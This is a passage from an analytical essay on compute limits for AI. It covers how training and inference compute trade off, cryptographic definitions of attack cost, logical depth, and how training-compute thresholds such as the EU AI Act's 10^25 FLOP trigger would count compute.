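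The transformer does save consecutive steps, because its passes for different moves can run in parallel and each goes through only 16 layers. Some depth was still necessary. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network but kept the number of weights the same, versions with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. A limit on consecutive steps would therefore do much less to stop a player of this kind than a limit on total FLOP.

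### The 2023 estimate for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also used published data to study several techniques that trade training compute for inference compute in language models. They estimated that, for most language tasks, a developer could use about a tenth of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. They excluded tasks that need specific facts or very particular skills, such as knowing which words rhyme.

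AlphaCode, a DeepMind system, generates many candidate programs for each contest problem. A version with a tenth of the training compute could match the original by using about 30 times as much inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that when the system can check every attempt with little compute, five to six orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute. They had little confidence in this estimate, because it extends a curve to twice the range of the data, and results on a set of mathematics problems leveled off.

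A limit on running steps pushes developers towards more training and less inference. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most tasks, using 10 to 100 times more compute in training could cut inference compute by a factor of at least 10. The table converts some of the measurements behind this estimate from orders of magnitude into multiples.

| Method | Task | Reduction in running compute | Increase in training compute |
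|---|---|---|---|
| More training, less search (Jones) | Hex | 15 times | 10 times |
| The same, for strong players (Villalobos and Atkinson) | Hex | 13 times | 40 times |
| A smaller model, trained for longer | Predicting text | 5 times | 16 times |
| Pruning | Recognizing images | 10 times | 5 times |

*Pruning* removes the smallest weights from a trained network, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about ten rounds leave a tenth of the network. Total training compute is only about 4.5 times that of a single run, because each round trains a smaller network than the last. The favorable rate in the table may not apply to language models, since the largest image networks may have had more weights than they could use.

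Suppose a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, and a regulator lowers the running limit to 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer. By the general estimate, the developer could keep the same performance by training with 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 10 to 100 times the original amount. The developer could not repeat this exchange indefinitely, because each method in the table eventually stops helping.

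The estimate predates the first reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to measure the exchange for chains of thought.

### A test with reasoning models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the estimate on newer models in August 2026. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it alone for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed international limits on training compute. He combined published benchmark scores and token counts with estimates of training compute, and did not run any models.

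Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by number of output tokens, then averaged the ten highest scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the printed counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Both figures are within the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

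These differences are in tokens, whereas a running limit would usually count FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson observed that the computation for one pass was usually close to the square root of the training compute. By that rule, a model trained with ten times as much compute uses about three times as much computation per token, so the factor of 14 in tokens becomes about 4.5 in FLOP, or less than 0.7 orders of magnitude. The rule is less reliable for recent models, many of which are smaller relative to their training compute or use only some of their weights for each token.

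Returns from extra tokens eventually flattened on all four benchmarks and in every release period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A cap on tokens therefore leaves room for improvement through training.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that it groups the highest scorers from different developers and release dates, so the models with more training compute may also have better algorithms and data. There were also few results for each combination of training compute, tokens and release date, and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. The analysis covers tokens in a single run of a benchmark, and doesn't measure the effect of making many attempts and choosing the best.

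### Close to a fixed running budget

Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a better comparison. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the larger model used nine times as much training compute and has 117 billion weights instead of 21 billion. But both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion and the smaller one 3.6 billion, so the larger does only about 1.4 times as much computation per token.

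The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget tested, though running it took nearly the same amount of computation. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. These rates of gain are rough because each comes from only two settings of reasoning effort per model.

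Researchers have less often measured what language models can do without writing out reasoning. Ruoss and colleagues did so in their chess study. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the record of the game leading up to each puzzle and had it continue with a move. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 1755 against other programs on Lichess. AlphaZero's policy network, which picks a move in one pass, solved 56.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played respectably without search or a chain of thought, even though chess was only a small part of what it had learned.

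Newer or larger models are not always better at this. Ruoss and colleagues left out GPT-4 because it had struggled in an earlier test to complete games without illegal moves. What a model can do in one pass seems to depend on both how its developers trained it and how much compute they used.

Ruiloba Portilla found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 per year. A different way of averaging the same data gave 32,000, and leaving out one group of models reduced that to 27. Prices fall partly because models improve and partly because chips do. Better chips don't reduce the number of FLOP in an answer, so a limit measured in FLOP would weaken more slowly than these figures suggest.

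Ruiloba Portilla also found that models are shrinking by a factor of 0.58 per year relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute. This shows that developers are choosing smaller models, but it doesn't show how small a model can be and still reach a given score. There may be a minimum. He cites Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they have, because common tasks take up their capacity.

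### Distilling written reasoning

Developers can train a new language model on the best results of an old model's long reasoning, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if the new model is better than the old one, developers can repeat the process without making the model any larger. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a greater threat to limits on training compute than long reasoning in deployed models. He found that the conditions for such a cycle are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and models smaller, but public benchmark data don't show whether any developer has made this cycle work.

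Distillation can reduce inference compute in two ways. A student with fewer weights uses less computation per token, even if its chain of thought is as long as its teacher's, while one trained to give the answer directly uses fewer tokens. The chess transformer is an extreme example of the second, because it was trained only on Stockfish's conclusions and not on the moves searched to reach them.

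Shortening a language model's chain of written steps is likely to work best for questions that resemble its training data. The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested on mathematics problems still needed written steps after training.

Go also has an advantage that most tasks lack, because its rules determine who won. If nothing reliably identifies the better answers, a model can end up learning to repeat its own mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues note a related limit, that a model trained by a fixed teacher is unlikely to become much better than the teacher.

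### When training beats another attempt

Two recent papers use simplified mathematical models to work out when a developer should use compute for training and when to use it for more attempts at each question. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) considers a system that makes k attempts at each one, with a perfect checker that recognizes a correct answer.

Each question has its own probability p that a single attempt succeeds. At least one of k attempts will almost certainly succeed if p is much larger than 1/k, and all will probably fail if p is much smaller. The failure rate after k attempts is therefore roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. In Levi's model, when training is complete, this share is proportional to 1/k^β, where β is larger if very hard questions are rarer.

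A system with too little training also fails on questions that aren't especially hard, because its own errors are large. This adds a second term, so that

failure rate ≈ A/k^β + B/k^γ

A and B don't depend on k, and γ increases as training reduces the system's errors. For large k, the term with the smaller exponent dominates. If γ is 0.5 and β is larger, making 100 times as many attempts reduces the failure rate by a factor of 10. If further training raises γ to 1, still below β, the same increase in attempts reduces the failure rate by a factor of 100.

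Training thus makes each additional attempt more useful until γ reaches β. Levi concludes that developers should put compute into training up to about that point and into attempts afterwards. A running limit that fixes k prevents developers from adding attempts, but training can still reduce the failure rate because it continues to lower the constants after the exponent stops improving.

Levi checked the prediction in a small distillation experiment. A language model, Flan-T5-XL, wrote solutions to school math problems, and a much smaller model, Flan-T5-small, learned from between 10 and 6,309 of them. As the number of examples grew, the benefit of extra attempts increased and then leveled off, as predicted. The theory covers only a model whose last layer is trained and that gives simple numerical answers, so the experiment supports the general pattern but not any exact exchange rate.

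Checkers are rarely perfect. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a system that generates k numerical answers and has a judge score them. If the judge knows the correct answer and always picks the closest attempt, then for large k the average squared error is about

(πs²/k²) × exp(Δ²/s²)

Here, s is the spread of the system's answers, and Δ is the distance between their average and the correct answer. The 1/k² arises because the closest of k random attempts is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k. Doubling the number of attempts therefore divides the error by four.

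The second factor is only about 2.7 when Δ equals s, but it is about 8,100 when Δ is three times s, and the system then needs 90 times as many attempts to make up for it. Attempts are a poor substitute for training when Δ is much larger than s, because a system whose answers cluster around the wrong value will rarely produce a good one by chance, whereas training can move the whole cluster.

Halder and Pehlevan find that extra attempts help more than extra training data when the judge is good, the task is easy and the system already has plenty of data. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. If the judge is poor, there is a best number of attempts, beyond which the error rises because the judge has more chances to pick a bad answer that it scores highly. A limit on attempts could therefore improve such a system. They also saw the error rise when one language model judged another's answers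 to school mathematics problems. With a judge trained to check each step of the reasoning, the error kept falling almost steadily as attempts increased.

### Separating compute, algorithms and data

A system can improve at a fixed running budget because its developers used more training compute, a better algorithm (including a better network design) or better data. Only the first requires a larger training run, so a cap on training compute might not stop the other two. To tell their effects apart, an experimenter has to change one while holding the others and the running budget fixed.

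Jones's experiment varies training compute while holding running cost fixed. Within one training run, the network's size and the search per move stay the same, so every snapshot costs the same to run. Each network improved from random play and then leveled off at a skill level that depended on its size. More training compute also means more data, because the program generates its own by playing, but it gets no data from outside. For language models, Roberts and colleagues come close to this comparison by varying model size and training length under fixed caps.

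Ruoss and colleagues varied data and design separately. For each size of network, puzzle accuracy rose with the number of games in the training set. Accuracy also depended on the kind of label. A network with 9 million weights solved 83.3% of the puzzles after learning from evaluations of individual moves, but 77.5% after learning from evaluations of whole positions, although both versions make about one pass per legal move. A further test with equal amounts of data indicated that most of the difference arose because there were more move evaluations than position evaluations.

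They also changed the formula that training uses to measure errors, keeping the network and data the same. The network solved 82.0% of the puzzles with the best formula and 80.6% with the worst. Changing the number of layers had a far larger effect, raising the share solved from 41% to about 80% with the same number of weights. Better algorithms can therefore make a large difference with the same training data and a fixed amount of computation at inference.

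Comparisons between projects are less clear. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes networks designed specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own networks of similar size and use fewer FLOP, and they credit the design. But the two projects also differ in aims and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect. The gain in single-pass play from the AlphaGo of 2015 to AlphaGo Zero is even harder to explain, because DeepMind changed the network, the training method, the data and the amount of training.

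The two gpt-oss models have the same developer and release date, which makes large differences in algorithms less likely. But the larger model was trained with more compute and has more weights to store what it learns, and OpenAI may have used different data for each. Ruiloba Portilla's broader comparison found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, but it can't separate these causes at all.

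Some studies express an algorithmic improvement as an equivalent amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning improved models as much as ten times the training compute would have improved similar models without reasoning. But reasoning models use more running compute, so this figure is weak evidence of what they could do under a tight running limit.

A developer could separate the causes by training one model on each combination of old and new compute, algorithm and data, then testing them all with the same running budget. With two versions of each, that takes eight training runs, which would be extremely expensive at the scale of a leading model. The developer would probably use small models and extrapolate, but the small runs would miss the improvements that appear only in large models.

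## Counting the cost of finding the program

Holding the computation used at run time fixed shows what extra training achieves, but measuring only that computation leaves out the training itself. Cryptographers made this omission when they first tried to define security in exact numbers. They measured a system's security by the highest probability with which any program within a given resource limit could break it, so the result depends on which resources count toward the limit.

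### Execution time and program length

In 1994, Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway limited an attacker by the number of steps its program executes and the number of queries it makes to the system under attack. Bernstein and Lange illustrate the flaw in this limit with a program for the digits of pi. The program receives a position from 0 to 7 as three bits, branches on each bit in turn, and returns the digit written at the end of the branch it reaches: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 or 6. It executes four steps, because the branches it skips are not counted. A program of the same kind for the first 2ᵏ digits takes k + 1 steps, and one that finds any P-256 key takes 258.

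The 1994 paper discussed DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys. An attacker with a sorted table of all 2⁵⁶ keys could break it in very few steps, so DES was insecure under the paper's definition. Such a table helps only if a program can jump straight to the entry it needs, as *Computation with Large Advice* (2023) notes. The 1994 paper also proved that a method for authenticating messages is secure if the cipher is. But no cipher of this kind could meet the definition, so the theorem did not show that the method was secure with any of them.

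In 2000, Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway changed the measure of an attack to its execution time plus the length of its program. An attack that uses a table of 2⁵⁶ keys then comes to at least 2⁵⁶, no better than trying every key. But this change does not rule out more efficient uses of precomputation. Bernstein and Lange's attack on P-256 still comes to only about 2⁸⁵, because the new measure doesn't count the work of building its table.

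The advice can also be tiny. One test of a cipher is whether a program can distinguish its output, under a secret random key, from that of a random permutation. Bernstein and Lange consider a program that takes the outputs for 0 and 1, appends a fixed 192-bit string, and hashes the result to one bit. For a random permutation, this bit is 1 almost exactly half the time. For AES, the bit depends only on the key, and the share of keys that give a 1 differs slightly from half by chance. The difference is typically around 2⁻⁶⁵, but the best of the 2¹⁹² possible strings should raise it to at least 2⁻⁶¹. Finding such a string would mean trying about 2¹⁸⁹ of them, with 2¹²⁸ hashes for each. The finished program is short and fast, so counting its length as well as its running steps makes almost no difference.

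The 2000 definition underestimates how much computation attacks need, which could be defended as caution, but Bernstein and Lange argue that it also misleads people about which system is safer. For elliptic curves over a field of 2²¹⁰ elements, researchers expected the best attack to take about 2¹⁰⁴ steps, but Menezes, Teske and Weng found one that takes at most 2⁹¹. Specialists therefore prefer the field of 2²¹¹ elements. The 2000 definition puts the security of the first field at only 2⁷⁰, because it counts an attack that would run in 2⁷⁰ steps but take 2¹⁴⁰ steps to find. By that measure, the 2⁹¹ attack doesn't lower the first field's security, and the second field is hardly any safer.

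### Four repairs

Bernstein and Lange examine four ways to repair the definition. The first, which they reject, is to count the gates in a circuit that carries out the attack. A single lookup in a table of N entries then needs about N gates, because the circuit must be able to reach every entry. But a circuit can process N independent lookups together by sorting them along with the table, which takes about as many gates as a program takes steps. The lookups in the precomputed attacks can be batched this way, so the attacks need about as many gates as they did steps.

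The second repair, which Bernstein and Lange recommend, multiplies the area of the chip that carries out the attack by the time it takes. Stored data take up area that an attacker could have filled with processors instead. Suppose a chip stores 2⁸⁵ precomputed points and makes a single walk of about 2⁸⁵ steps to break a P-256 key. Its area times its time is about 2¹⁷⁰, which is worse than the standard attack. Running as many simultaneous walks as there are stored points lowers the product to about 2¹²⁸, the same as without precomputation. For attacks on AES with a high chance of success, a small circuit can replace each stored key by computing it from scratch in the time available, so precomputation brings almost no benefit.

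Bernstein and Lange also argue that area times time describes real machines better than counting steps does. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps, but area times time grows as about n^1.5 because data must travel across the chip. In the best energy measurements they cite, a computer sorted 43,700 items per joule from a list of 10¹⁰ and 9,700 per joule from a list of 10¹², so the energy per item rose by a factor of 4.5. The predicted factor is 1.2 based on step counts and 10 based on area times time. They expect better chips to bring the measured factor closer to 10.

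This repair is much less effective for trained models. It removes the benefit of precomputation in these attacks because a chip large enough to hold the table could recompute it during the attack. Training the example model with 100 billion weights took about six billion times as much computation as producing a 5,000-token answer, so the chips that produce the answer could not repeat the training in the same time. Area times time therefore counts the area needed to store the weights but not the computation needed to find them. It also leaves out the computation needed to find the 192-bit string, which takes up almost no area.

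The third repair, *constructivity*, charges for finding the attack. Let A be an attack and B a program that prints A. Bernstein and Lange propose to define the insecurity of a system as the highest probability with which A succeeds, over all programs B that meet three limits:

- B must be small.
- B must print A within a cost limit.
- A must run within its own cost limit.

Without the limit on B's size, B could contain a copy of A and print it. A short B could also build the tables for P-256 by running for 2¹⁷⁰ steps if its running time were not limited. The probability must also include any random choices that B makes. Otherwise, the best B would be a tiny program that prints random bits, because some sequence of random bits is an excellent attack.

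These limits still permit ordinary attacks. A chip with billions of identical units for testing AES keys is large but has a simple pattern, so a small program can print its design with little computation. By contrast, Bernstein and Lange know of no program that is much smaller than the precomputed AES attack and can print that attack in far fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. They recommend considering both constructivity and the product of area and time.

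The fourth repair is *uniformity*, which requires one attack program to work against a whole family of systems, such as RSA encryption with keys of every length. The resulting definition does not cover RSA with 3,072-bit keys, the system that people use, because a precomputed attack on that one length does not count as an attack on the family. A family of 2¹²⁸ variants of AES would stop an attacker from reusing a table, but cryptanalysts have little reason to study the variants. Bernstein and Lange reject uniformity because users need to know about specific systems. A deployed AI model is also a specific system.

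Uniformity and constructivity are easy to confuse because both exclude the most extreme cases of advice supplied without counting the work of finding it. The bases 2, 7 and 61 in the Miller–Rabin test give exact answers only up to a certain size, and another range may need other bases. They are therefore nonuniform advice, but people found them with modest work. The bits of Chaitin's Ω are also nonuniform advice, but nobody can compute them in general. A safety rule has to account for the first kind of advice and can ignore the second. Only constructivity distinguishes them, since both are nonuniform.

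### Programs that print programs

Bernstein and Lange ask whether the limit on B's size applies to real attackers. People find attacks, and a human brain is small by the standards of cryptanalysis, but a person can write a program that prints a larger program, which prints a larger one still. Bernstein and Lange suggest that every such chain should start with a program small enough for people to find, and that each program in the chain should have a limit on the computing resources it uses.

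We can merge later links in the chain. If B prints a second program that prints A, we can change the second program so that it runs A instead of printing it. The chain is then one link shorter, and the number of steps the last program takes is the number needed to find A plus the number needed to run it.

One objection to assuming a small starting point is that many people working together form quite a large chip, and they have already produced operating systems that take up several gigabytes. Bernstein and Lange conjecture in reply that a small program could simulate a large world with simple laws, in which life might evolve to human intelligence and then work on breaking the cipher. If so, a small program could eventually print whatever people can invent. They acknowledge that the simulated world might be too small or too slow, or that its laws might not favor intelligence. Even if the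 conjecture is true, the simulation could take an enormous amount of computation, so it supports the claim that a small B exists more strongly than the claim that running B is feasible.

### Training as the program that prints the model

In machine learning, B is the training program and A is the finished model. The limit on B becomes a limit on training compute, and the limit on A becomes a limit on running the model. This reading explains why neither limit is enough alone, but it fits less well in several places.

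The largest difficulty is the size of B. The code for a training run can be short, but B must also include the training data. At two bytes per token, 10 trillion tokens take up 20 terabytes, while 100 billion 16-bit weights take up 200 gigabytes. The training program is therefore about a hundred times larger than the model it outputs. Its data could contain the model's weights, and "training" might consist of copying them. Cryptographers chose a small B to exclude this case.

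Bernstein and Lange give an example in which outside knowledge defeats the definition. Two different inputs that give the same hash are called a *collision*. Suppose a manufacturer chooses two random gigabyte-long strings and builds a hash function that gives both the same hash. Anyone who reads the function's program knows a collision, but no small program B has a realistic chance of printing those strings. To avoid this, they suggest either restricting the definition to hash functions that a small program can produce or giving the attacker the function's program as an input. Someone setting a limit on AI training has a similar choice between restricting the data and counting them as part of what the system starts with.

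A developer may also train many models and release only the best. Since the definition includes B's random choices, the discarded runs count toward B's computation. If a developer trains from 100 random starting points at 10²³ FLOP each, finding the released model takes 10²⁵ FLOP, although its own training run takes only 10²³.

Chains of programs are easier to imagine for AI than for cryptanalysis. One model can write training examples for a second, which writes them for a third. If the limit applies to each training run separately, a chain of ten runs at 10²⁴ FLOP each can use 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and the last model can benefit from all of them. The total therefore has to include every training run in the chain.

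The last difficulty is that people disagree about what makes a plan dangerous, whereas cryptographers can define success exactly, for example as finding a key or distinguishing a cipher from random. The definition also covers every permitted B, including training methods nobody has invented, so experiments with today's methods can only give a lower bound on the maximum.

### One program in the sum of the two times

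The idea of merging two links in a chain leads to a simple argument for a *joint limit*, one that covers both producing a system and running it. Suppose a training program B takes P steps to produce a model A, and A takes T steps to answer a question. We can combine them into a single program C:

1. When a question arrives, C runs B and keeps the resulting model in memory.
2. C then runs A on the question and gives its answer.

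C does nothing before the question arrives, is only slightly longer than B, and takes about P + T steps. An ordinary program of about B's size can therefore answer anything the trained system can, in about P + T steps from when it receives the question. If no such program can do a task in that time, training cannot make the task possible within the joint limit.

A joint limit on training and running steps lets us use what is known about programs that start from scratch. The standard conjecture about P-256 is that finding a key with probability p takes about 2¹²⁸ × √p steps. The conjecture is false if precomputation isn't counted, but Bernstein and Lange consider such conjectures perfectly reasonable when it is. Take a joint limit of 6 × 10²⁴ steps, or about 2⁸², and generously treat each step as a whole addition on the curve. Under the conjecture, the probability of finding a key is then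 less than one in 10²⁷, however the developer divides the steps between training and running. If precomputation weren't counted, about 2⁸⁶ running steps would often be enough.

For some problems, the limit does not depend on a conjecture. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that programs can solve more problems if they have enough additional time. In one such problem, for a fixed joint limit of L steps, each question is the text of a program. The correct answer is "no" if that program answers "yes" within L steps when given its own text, and "yes" otherwise.

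Suppose C solves this problem and always answers within L steps. When C receives its own text, the correct answer is the opposite of C's answer, much as with the gatekeeper program described earlier. So no program can always solve the problem within L steps. But a program with somewhat more time can solve it by running the given program for L steps and reversing the result. Keeping track of another program's steps multiplies the time by roughly log L, about 83 for L = 10²⁵.

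The argument applies to any division of L between training and running. A limit on running alone gives no such guarantee, because P could be as large as the developer can afford.

### Why the training program's size matters

Limiting the number of steps B can run already restricts its size a little, since reading each bit takes at least one step. But a limit of 10²⁵ steps would let B read 10²⁵ bits, far more than anyone stores. Within that limit, B could contain the results of a 10³⁰-step computation and copy them into the model. The combined program C would then be fast only because that computation had been done beforehand.

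Size also determines which questions the hierarchy theorem covers. C is certain to fail when the question is C's own text, which is at least as long as B. If B is a one-megabyte program with no data, this question is about a million characters long, the length of a book. If B includes 20 terabytes of training data, the question is 20 terabytes long, and the theorem in this form does not cover questions that people could type.

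In *On Oracles and Algorithmic Methods for Proving Lower Bounds*, Vyas and Williams study how far the theorem can go beyond this. They start with the puzzle of producing a string that is not on a given list. For the list 011, 110, 100, we can take the first bit of the first string, the second bit of the second and the third bit of the third, and flip each one. This gives 101, which differs from every string on the list. The method works as long as the list has no more strings than each string has bits.

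Let each string list one program's answers to all 2ⁿ questions of n bits. The missing string is then a problem that none of those programs solves. With 2ⁿ positions, the method can rule out 2ⁿ programs, which is as many as we get by giving one program each possible n-bit advice string. The older proofs therefore stop at about n bits of advice. *New Non-uniform Lower Bounds for Uniform Classes* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2016) gives the usual limit as slightly less than n.

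Vyas and Williams prove a version for n + α bits of advice, but the time needed to solve the hard problem grows by a factor of at least 2^α. Ignoring smaller factors, ten more bits of advice multiply that time by about a thousand. They also show that proofs of this general type cannot do much better. For a question of 8,000 bits and a store of a megabyte, α is about eight million, so the theorem guarantees only that the store fails on problems that would take any possible computer far too long to solve.

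We can prove much more when the advice is small and the problems are very hard. Buhrman, Fortnow and Santhanam prove in *Unconditional Lower Bounds Against Advice* that, for every fixed power nᶜ, polynomial-time programs with nᶜ bits of advice fail on some problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose exponentially long solutions a program can check in exponential time. The question is still open if the power can be chosen after the problem, and Vyas and Williams note that polynomial-size circuits might solve every problem in NEXP.

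Counting the computation needed to find a circuit makes a similar difference. *Easiness Amplification and Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* points out that some problems solvable in n^1.002 steps have no circuits of size n^1.001 if a very fast program must generate the circuits. Without that condition, theorists could not prove that even one problem in a huge class of exponential-time problems needs at least 4n gates.

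The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems are out of reach, but those problems are about the behavior of programs and are constructed only so that no program within the limit can solve them. No one has proved that satisfiability, planning or breaking a particular cipher needs anywhere near 10²⁵ steps. Fortnow and Santhanam observe that hierarchy theorems provide the only unconditional separations known against polynomial-time classes. A joint limit might therefore exclude a contrived question about programs and still permit every task that people worry about. Choosing a useful limit requires evidence about those tasks.

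### How much computation a file contains

To enforce a joint limit, an inspector needs to know how much computation went into a model, and would ideally measure this from the weights. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett defined roughly such a quantity, *logical depth*, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012).

Bennett treats the shortest program that prints a string as the string's most plausible explanation. The program's running time is then the length of the string's most plausible history. A million zeros have a short, fast program, so they are shallow. A million random coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program just contains and prints them. The seven-piece chess table is probably deep. A short program can generate it from the rules of chess, but the computation took five months. A much faster program would probably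 have to contain a large part of the table.

The exact definition allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest. A string is *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Any such program, taken as an explanation of the string, therefore includes at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) says that a related measure, *computational depth*, captures the tradeoff between running time and extra bits of help.

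Bennett proved a *slow-growth law*, which states that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) proves a version for polynomial-time processes, and Doty and Moser prove it for two other weaker forms of depth. If the law applies to training, a short run is very unlikely to produce deep weights unless the data were already deep.

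Bennett's example of the second case is a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the flask's energy, but it brings in the results of billions of years of evolution. The bacteria then multiply quickly without adding much depth. Similarly, a short file can give a training run the results of far more computation than the run itself performs.

Depth measures past computation, not usefulness. A model could be deep and useless, for example if its weights recorded the result of hashing a number over and over. Bennett calls a string *wise* if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep strings easy to compute. The full list of answers to the halting problem is wise. Chaitin's Ω contains the same answers in much less space, but it takes so long to use that it is shallow and looks completely random.

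Inspectors cannot tell how deep a set of weights is just by examining it. To show that a model stayed within a training limit, they would have to prove that its weights are shallow, which would require a fast program that prints the weights and a proof that the program is nearly incompressible. Because of the halting problem, no general method can provide such proofs. Bennett notes that deep strings can be proved deep, but only with exponential effort. For a file of 1.6 × 10¹² bits, this could mean examining up to about 2^(1.6 × 10¹²) programs.

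The result can also depend heavily on the choice of s. At s = 0, depth is the running time of the shortest program. If s is large enough for a program to contain the whole string, the depth of an n-bit string falls to about n log n, according to *On the logical depth function* (2013). In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013), Antunes, Souto and Vitányi construct strings for which raising s by one bit reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. The depth of trained weights may be much less sensitive to s, but an inspector cannot check this.

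A developer could hide depth by taking a random string as long as the deep file and flipping each bit of the file where the string has a 1. The encrypted file looks random, and both it and the string are shallow, but together they recover the deep original. An inspector who saw only weights encrypted this way could learn nothing about the computation that produced them.

Bennett suggests a partial way around the problem. We cannot prove that a particular string is random, but we can show that tossing a coin produces random strings with high probability. Similarly, under standard cryptographic assumptions, we can show that a process produces depth without measuring the depth of any one result. An inspector should therefore measure computation during training, since the finished file is not enough.

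### What else a joint limit must count

The simulation argument depends on P + T including every step that contributed to the answer. A system can therefore exceed the limit in practice if it uses computation not included in that total.

The count should include the computation used to train any imported weights and the computation other models used to generate any of the training data. For example, a developer who adds 10²¹ FLOP of training to a published model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train has used the results of all the earlier training. Counting this computation requires records of where the data came from, since the amount used to produce a file can't be determined from the file itself. Human work and experiments have no agreed value in FLOP, so for these a rule can only limit the amount or type of data and treat the rest as part of what every developer starts with.

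If a system keeps notes between runs, the combined program C has to repeat the training and all k runs to reproduce the kth answer, which takes P + kT steps. A joint limit must therefore count every earlier run whose results the system can still read. If the system erases its memory between runs and nothing else carries the results forward, P + T steps are enough for each answer.

Copies that exchange results need the same treatment. A million copies that each produce a thousand answers, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, use 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the training compute in the earlier example. If they work together on one task, all of that compute counts as part of the same computation. Copies that share nothing do not improve any single answer, but they give more chances of success, so a rule about harm has to limit the number of even isolated runs.

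Calls to outside systems can bring in any amount of computation. A program can request a chess move from the Lichess server in only a few steps, but the answer depends on months of work by other machines. Cryptographers have limited such queries separately since the 1994 definition. A joint limit could add the outside system's computation to the total, including its training and preparation, or restrict the number of calls.

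Limiting the length of the replies is less effective. A thousand replies of 10,000 bits contain only 10 million bits, but unlike an advice string, they can depend on the question. The outside system can do a long computation after the question arrives and send back the result as a single bit. Vyas and Williams' theorem still holds if every program can call the same outside system, so some problems remain out of reach. But those problems may be about programs that make such calls, and the outside system may solve everything else. If a model can search the internet or ask people for help, nobody can add up the computation behind the replies, so the only workable limit is on the calls themselves.

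## Compute limits in law and in proposed agreements

A government can use a FLOP threshold as a trigger or a cap. Under a *trigger*, a developer whose model passes the threshold must report it, test it or publish information about it, but may go on training. A *cap* forbids exceeding the threshold. The European Union, California and New York have all chosen triggers. The main proposal for a cap is a draft international agreement. All of these thresholds apply to training, so they don't cover the computation a model does when it runs.

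### The European Union's threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can object that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not that safeguards make it harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

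These duties have applied since August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that a year later the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An amendment in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

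The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this includes, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning both count. So does generating *synthetic data* (training material produced by a model), unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts too.

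The guidelines' counting rules don't mention reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct answers. But this stage changes the weights, and the Commission counts all compute that contributes directly to changing them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, also reads the Act as counting inference done during training.

Providers may leave out several kinds of compute:

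- training the teacher model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations, and experiments that contributed only lessons for the researchers

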